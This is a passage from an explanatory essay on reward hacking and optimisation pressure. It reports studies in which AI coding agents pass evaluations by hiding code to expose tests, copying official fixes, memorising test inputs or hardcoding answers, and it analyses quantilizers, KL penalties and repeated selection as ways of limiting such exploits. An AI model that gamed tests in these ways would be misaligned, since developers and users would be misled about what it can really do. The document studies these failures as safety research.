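Newer models can also pass by finding the answer or tampering with the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests, which it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

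| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so every attempt on those tasks must have involved cheating. Counting cheating attempts as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

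*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. Language-model judges checked each run for evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the evaluation. The next table covers SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects. A task counts as exploited if any of the model's passing runs on it involved a confirmed exploit, so the percentages are shares of tasks, not runs.

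| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Rates were much lower on some other benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 13% of the tasks compared. The judges seem fairly reliable, although the check was small. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed with each other on 31, and the judges gave the same label as they did on all 31.

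The sharp drop in the newest models may reflect differences in the test setups rather than greater honesty. Agents most often cheated by reading the official fix in the project's version history, and the setups differed in whether agents could reach that history or the internet. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had exploited 12 of those 13. We would expect this if f falls on tasks where g is low, since the passes become failures.

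Whether copying the official fix is a false success depends on what the designer wants. The copied code works, which is enough for someone who only needs the bug fixed but misleads someone measuring the model's ability. A new bug has no official fix to copy, so these rates are poor estimates of f in everyday use. But other exploits, such as writing a program that memorizes the tests, would work just as well on new problems.

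### Do models cheat more on harder tasks?

If f rises as g falls, the false share grows faster than in the first table. If f were 1% instead of 0.1% in the last row, the false share there would be 99%.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave five models three puzzle games, each at five levels of difficulty, and planted a bug in the game's code and a file containing the solution. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty. But each combination had only ten runs, and reading the solution file counted as a hack whether or not the model went on to win. Forbidding hacks lowered the rate for all five models without eliminating it.

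Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. The RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, but the model could also see the whole scoring function there. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that, on tasks models solve only some of the time, frontier models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out.

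In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system, and used program size as a rough measure of difficulty. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined them. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 percentage points for systems under 10,000 lines and reached 100 points for some over 25,000. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and a genuine but unfinished program also produces a gap.

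Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, but they generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), whose tasks have no honest solution that passes the tests. On those tasks g is zero and every pass is false. Both results make sense if stronger models have a higher g on tasks they can do and a higher f on tasks they can't. If so, a more capable model could be more trustworthy on ordinary work but less trustworthy on tasks at the limit of its ability.

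*EvilGenie* (2025) found that three commercial coding agents wrote test answers directly into their programs on 0% to 2.1% of 145 clearly worded problems. Each agent did so on two to four of only nine ambiguous problems (22% to 44%). This cheating generally fell as models solved more of the benchmark, but *EvilGenie* cautions that models may be cheating on harder tasks instead.

### What an imitator leaves possible

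Even if the base distribution imitates people who would never cheat, f may not be tiny. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitator has to assign some probability to behaviour its demonstrators would avoid, because it has too little data to rule that behaviour out.

Suppose a demonstrator never takes some action, but the imitator takes it one time in 1,000. The imitation is still very good, since the KL divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly has an infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator, because it sometimes does something the demonstrator never does. An agent that stays close to the imitator is therefore not guaranteed to stay close to the demonstrator.

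Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. Any explanation that fits the data has a variant with an added rule to pursue the highest score after some event that has never happened. Until the event happens, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can count against the variant. If the rule takes Δ bits to write, the variant keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.

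Once the event happens, an agent can switch to the high-scoring policy while adding at most Δ bits (about 0.69Δ nats) to the KL divergence in total, no matter how long it then continues. The rule can be short because "search for whatever scores highest" is a short instruction. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

The argument counts more against KL limits than against probability caps. If Δ is 20, a KL budget of 14 nats is enough to make the switch certain. A quantilizer that chose once among whole policies, with q at 1%, would make the switch at most about 0.01% of the time. But if a task is so hard that finding a genuine success requires a q of one in a million, the cap gives almost no protection either.

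Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the agent's base model. The agent's reward was higher when a second model rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start of the conversation, because once both sides had been silent for a while, the base model also predicted more silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

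A budget of 10 nats roughly allows an agent to adopt a behaviour that the base model shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations stay silent even that often, so they think the agent was further from the human data than from the model. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The experiment produced an unhelpful teacher rather than a catastrophe, and Mixtral is only a rough stand-in for the theorem's ideal imitator.

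The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the demonstrator allows, and the leftover probability is the chance that it asks a person for help instead. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and people would have to be available to help.

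### Base models already trained on graders

Developers have already trained many current language models to pass graders, so these models aren't pure imitators. That training can raise f before a designer draws any samples.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a few false successes can spread. The researchers used an arithmetic puzzle that a model could solve honestly or pass by editing the puzzle or its test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 example solutions, and the researchers kept only the 15,599 that passed, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of those were cheats, which the filter couldn't remove because they had passed.

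When the researchers trained eight models by reinforcement learning without these examples, only two learned to cheat. They then trained the other models on the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of those models then cheated more than 96% of the time, although one model of similar size hardly cheated. In a further test with smaller models, the researchers kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share that were cheats. Models trained on a larger share of cheats started cheating earlier, which suggests that the cheats in the examples caused the behavior.

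The ideal KL-penalized policy leaves the ratio of false to genuine successes unchanged, but real training can shift it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that each update changes settings that affect many answers at once, so an update that favours correct answers over failures may favour false successes even more. False successes also influence each update in proportion to their share of passes. In one simple simulation, correctness rose when 10% of passes were false at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were.

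They also trained a small language model to replace a string of digits, using a grader that checked only the last two. The prompt included a wrong answer with the right last two digits. At first, the model gave a mix of correct answers, wrong answers that passed and wrong answers that failed. After training, 99.4% of its answers passed but only 2.2% were correct, so about 98% of the passes were false.

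A designer could avoid these problems by sampling from a model trained without reinforcement learning, but it may rarely solve hard tasks. Suppose its f and g are both 0.01%, so half its passes are false. If reinforcement learning raises f to 0.5% and g to 10%, false successes become 50 times more common, but only about 5% of passes are false. The model without reinforcement learning is the better choice only if reinforcement learning raises f by a larger factor than g.

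### Better graders and cleaner base models

But f isn't fixed, because developers can remove cheats from training data, write better tests and block known exploits. In some areas they can nearly eliminate false successes. For example, Stroebl and colleagues point out that a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, though someone still has to check that the theorem is the right one.

Checking a sample of passes can also help during training. Moya and colleagues repeated the digit task with a correction based on whether audited answers were right. When they audited a quarter of the passes, 95.2% of the trained model's answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited every pass. They also prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary, because the training record looks the same whether the passes are genuine or false.

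However, the harder the task, the further the repairs must reduce f. To keep the false share below 1%, f must be below about 0.3% when g is 30%, but below about one in a million when g is 0.01%.

Luo and colleagues repaired three benchmark tasks and found that blocking a known exploit may not be enough. One early patch removed the official solution from the version history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the researchers removed that copy, no later attempt reached the protected material.

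In another task, which was to reconstruct a robot's design, three models had downloaded the design. With internet access blocked, each model tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts passed. A designer who resamples on the repaired task will therefore mostly get failures, which are at least easy to see.

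## Selection repeated over steps and training rounds

A quantilizer's probability cap applies to only one selection. With q = 10%, a quantilizer makes no action more than 10 times as likely as it is in the base distribution. But if an agent quantilizes at each of ten steps, the caps multiply, and a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution.

Suppose a stock market crashes only if a trader makes ten particular trades in a row, and a human makes each of them 10% of the time. The human would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts. If each trade is the highest-scoring option at its step, the quantilizer completes the sequence every time.

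Harms are easier to limit when they don't build on each other. If each trade does its own hidden damage and earlier trades don't affect later ones, ten trades with q at 10% do at most ten times the total damage of ten human trades. But independent risks still add up. A quantilizer with q at 1% has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking an exploit from the million plans on each draw, so over 1,000 draws it has a 63% chance of picking at least one, compared with 1% for the base distribution.

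### Ten rounds of best-of-4

Best-of-n sampling compounds in the same way if a developer trains a model to reproduce its own best outputs and then selects again. The best of four outputs, each already the best of four, is the best of sixteen. If training copies the winners perfectly, ten rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576. The results for the million plans are as follows.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | Chance of an exploit | Average true value |
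|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.004% | 51.8 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.06% | 71.3 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1% | 94.0 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4% | 91.2 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 15% | 80.6 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 48% | 49.3 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 99.997% | Under 0.01 |

The first five rounds look like steady progress, but three rounds later half the outputs are exploits. Each round can at most quadruple the exploit rate, so a developer who checks outputs between rounds has a chance to stop in time. A sample of 300 outputs taken after the fifth round would contain about three exploits on average.

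A KL penalty also weakens with repetition if the developer replaces the base model with the trained one after each round. Each round multiplies an outcome's probability by another factor of exp(U/β), up to a constant. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, the ideal policy after i rounds is the same as after a single round with a penalty of strength β/i. In the million-plan example, one round with β = 4 gives an exploit 0.35% of the time. The rate rises to 13% after four rounds (equivalent to β = 1) and 96% after eight (β = 0.5).

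With a pass/fail grader, ideal selection has no further effect once every output passes, but real training can still change the ratio of genuine to false successes.

### Selecting a whole run at once

An agent can avoid multiplying the caps by selecting once among complete runs. If it draws whole ten-trade sequences from the human trader's distribution and picks from the top 10%, the chance of the crash is at most one in a billion.

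Picking once from whole runs gives a lower score than picking at every step. Suppose a run has ten independent steps, each step's score follows a standard normal distribution, and the run's score is the sum of the step scores. Picking from the top 10% at every step gives an average total of 17.5, while picking once from the top 10% of whole runs gives 5.5. With 100 steps, the averages are 175 and 17.5. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the quantilizer's known weaknesses.

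The agent would need a q of about 1 in 26 million to average 17.5 over ten steps with a single selection. Its cap would still be far below ten billion, so selecting whole runs gives a better guarantee for the same score. But finding one such run by random sampling would take about 26 million complete runs, compared with about 100 single-step samples for the agent that selects at every step. An agent that selects whole runs would also have to score them before carrying any out, which requires a simulator or very good predictions.

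### Choosing where to collect rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that act over many steps and see a false reward in some states. For example, a house robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. If the errors could be anywhere and take any form, no agent can guarantee a loss less than half the worst possible loss. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one.

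The researchers then made the problem easier by assuming that only a few states have false rewards, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximizes the reward it sees can still miss nearly all the true reward it could have earned. So can an agent that treats the reward only as evidence about the true reward, because it too settles on one state, whose reward may be false.

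Their quantilizing agent instead visits every state, picks one at random from those with a reward of at least δ, and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and by assumption at least a share 1 − δ of the states qualify. If a share ε of all states is corrupt, at most ε/(1 − δ) of the qualifying states are, so the average true reward is at least

δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is 1 − √ε, which guarantees (1 − √ε)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the guaranteed value is about 0.94 out of a possible 1.

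This agent avoids compounding because it selects only once. But in most tasks, an agent can't keep earning rewards by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues warn against simply sampling from the policies with high rewards. If many routes lead through the same corrupt state, they all score well, and a random draw just picks one of them.

Their remedy is to sample policies according to the states that supply the rewards, assigning each state to at most one policy. A policy that collects rewards from many states is then more likely to be chosen than one that depends on a single state. The guarantee can be weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards. The researchers also call the method unsuitable for practical use, since it requires estimating the value of every fixed policy. Even counting only policies without randomness, a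 grid of 25 squares with five possible moves has about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies.

They tested the simpler agent on a small grid. Goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning and its softmax variant are standard reinforcement learning methods.

| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
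|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With four goals, picking evenly among the five rewarding squares would average 0.72, and the quantilizers came close. With one goal, picking evenly between the two rewarding squares would average 0.45, but two of the three quantilizers did far worse. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that selects only once and happens to choose the corrupt square stays on it. Selecting once does, however, prevent risks from compounding.

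### Capping the time spent in each state

A later generalization of the quantilizer limits how often an agent ends up in each state, rather than how likely it is to take each action. It assumes an environment with finitely many states and known rules, and a reference policy σ, such as typical human behaviour. It also assumes that the reward R omits a penalty, which can be any non-negative function of the current state that averages at most 1 under σ.

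A *quantilal policy* is one that does best under the worst such penalty, when each unit of penalty costs η points of reward. The worst penalty falls entirely on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately, so the quantilal policy maximizes

E_π[R] − η · max_s( d_π(s) / d_σ(s) ),

where d_π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s. (Later steps can count for less.) The ratio is a probability cap on states, and it covers the whole run, however many steps the run has. If η is at least as large as the average amount by which the reward overrates the reference policy's states, the maximized quantity is a lower bound on the agent's average true reward.

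In the trading example, suppose the crash is a state that ends the run, and the human trader reaches it once in ten billion attempts. A policy with a cap of 10 reaches it at most once in a billion attempts, even if every individual trade looks ordinary.

Quantilal policies are also much easier to compute than the general agent of Everitt and colleagues. When each step matters less than the one before by a constant factor, an algorithm based on linear programming finds a quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the environment's description. The assumption about the penalty makes this hard to use in practice. If the harm depends on the order of events, the state must record what has happened so far, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the run. In any case, nobody has a complete list of states for the real world.

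### Will a quantilizer's successors be quantilizers?

An agent that acts for long enough may also improve itself or build other agents. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it does. One decision to build a maximizer could then remove every limit on later decisions.

Taylor had already considered a version of this problem. Building a maximizer is often a good way to pass a threshold, so an agent that accepts anything above the threshold might well build one. A quantilizer chooses in proportion to the base distribution, so if people hardly ever hand a task to a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

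This reply works well for a single decision but weakens over many. If people would build a maximizer in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer with q at 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of building one in each decision. At that rate, the chance that it builds at least one over 10,000 decisions is 63%. The one-in-a-million figure is also too low for some kinds of work. Programmers routinely write software that searches for the highest score, and a base distribution taken from their work would include such programs.

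### Do developers still keep a fixed base?

Much recent training of reasoning models uses a program to check each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this training, samples a group of answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The original version includes a KL penalty.

*DAPO*, from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. To avoid reward hacking, it uses no reward model. It scores responses by whether the final answer is right and deducts points for those that run too long. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from near 0% to 50% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. This doesn't show that removing the penalty helped, because the paper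 attributes the improvement over ordinary GRPO, from 30% to 50%, to other changes. The paper also reports that the final reward on training questions often had little correlation with accuracy on validation questions, which it interprets as a sign of overfitting.

*DAPO* does keep a limit on each round of updates, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% in one round. But the next round starts from the new probability, so these limits multiply as well. Nineteen rounds would be enough to take a token from 1% to nearly 100%.

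*UloRL* (2025) and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason* (2026) follow *DAPO* in leaving out the penalty, while *Logic-RL* (2025) keeps one even though its rewards come from fixed rules. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual penalty confines a model to reasoning the base model could already produce, which limits how much it can improve. A designer worried about exploits might still want the model confined in this way.

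How much the penalty lowers performance depends on its strength. In an experiment in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a β of 0.001 preserved the model's performance, while a β of 0.1 lowered it by more than five percentage points compared with GRPO without the penalty.

### Resetting the reference

A third option is to keep the penalty but update the reference model it is measured from. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way in eight successive runs. When scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving, the researchers made the current model the new reference and restarted the optimizer, because the penalty had come to dominate the updates and was holding back further learning.

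Near the end of the first run, performance on held-out programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, training with the same settings brought further gains. Across all the runs, the researchers report improvements of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the improvement on logic puzzles came from better formatting, because the original model often put its answers to easy puzzles in the wrong format. The resets coincided with other changes, such as new training data and a penalty for answers that never ended, so it is unclear how much the resets themselves helped.

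The penalty was tiny, with β at 0.0001. Under the paper's formula, a model could move 100 nats from its reference and lose only 0.01 points, while a correct mathematics answer earns one point. The ideal policy would therefore be almost unrestricted even without resets. Any benefit must come from how the penalty affects the course of training, and the researchers found that it helped keep the model's answers varied.

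*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a cleaner comparison, with a reward model as the proxy and a separate gold model for true value. It compares resets with a penalty that stayed tied to the original model but weakened to β/i in round i. The two methods would give the same result if every round reached its ideal policy. In practice, the weakening penalty did better than a constant one, and resets did better still. The paper's suggested explanation is that each reset keeps the model close to the region that worked well in the previous round. More training between resets also gave more true reward for a given divergence.

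Repeated selection with a moving reference improved measured performance in these experiments. But most of the evidence from checkable rewards is about mathematics, where a correct final answer is close to what the designer wants. *DAPO* rewrote its problems to have whole-number answers so that the checker would make fewer mistakes. These results are much weaker evidence about programming tasks, where a cheating program can pass the tests.

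Moya and colleagues explain that the reference matters more in such cases because a KL penalty limits how much the rate of cheating can change but doesn't favour a decrease over an increase. The penalty guarantees a low rate only if the reference rarely cheats and the divergence stays small. If a model has learned to cheat by the time its reference is reset, the penalty then holds it close to a model that cheats.

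### Adding up the selection

NVIDIA started from a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning. If someone uses best-of-100 on NVIDIA's resulting model, the cap of 100 applies only to that last step. The total cap is the product of the caps at every stage, and nobody has set or measured a cap for most of the stages.

Adding up the KL divergence of each stage doesn't give the divergence between the first and last distributions either. Raising the share of exploits from 1% to 10% takes 0.14 nats, and raising it from 10% to 50% takes another 0.51. These sum to 0.65 nats, but the divergence from first to last is 1.61. The gap widens with more stages, and over a hundred well-chosen steps the sum would be only about 0.01 nats. So a tight KL limit with frequent resets may hardly limit the final model.

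A developer who still has the original model can measure the total divergence by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the final model's outputs. For most purposes, however, auditing the final model is more useful, because that model is the base distribution for any later selection. Its measured share of bad outputs and the cap on later selection together limit the risk, whatever happened in training.

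That works for failures common enough to show up in an audit. A catastrophe that might occur once in a billion outputs would be too rare to show up. The main reason to expect it to be that rare was that people almost never do such things, and this reason gets weaker as each round of selection moves the outputs further from human behaviour.
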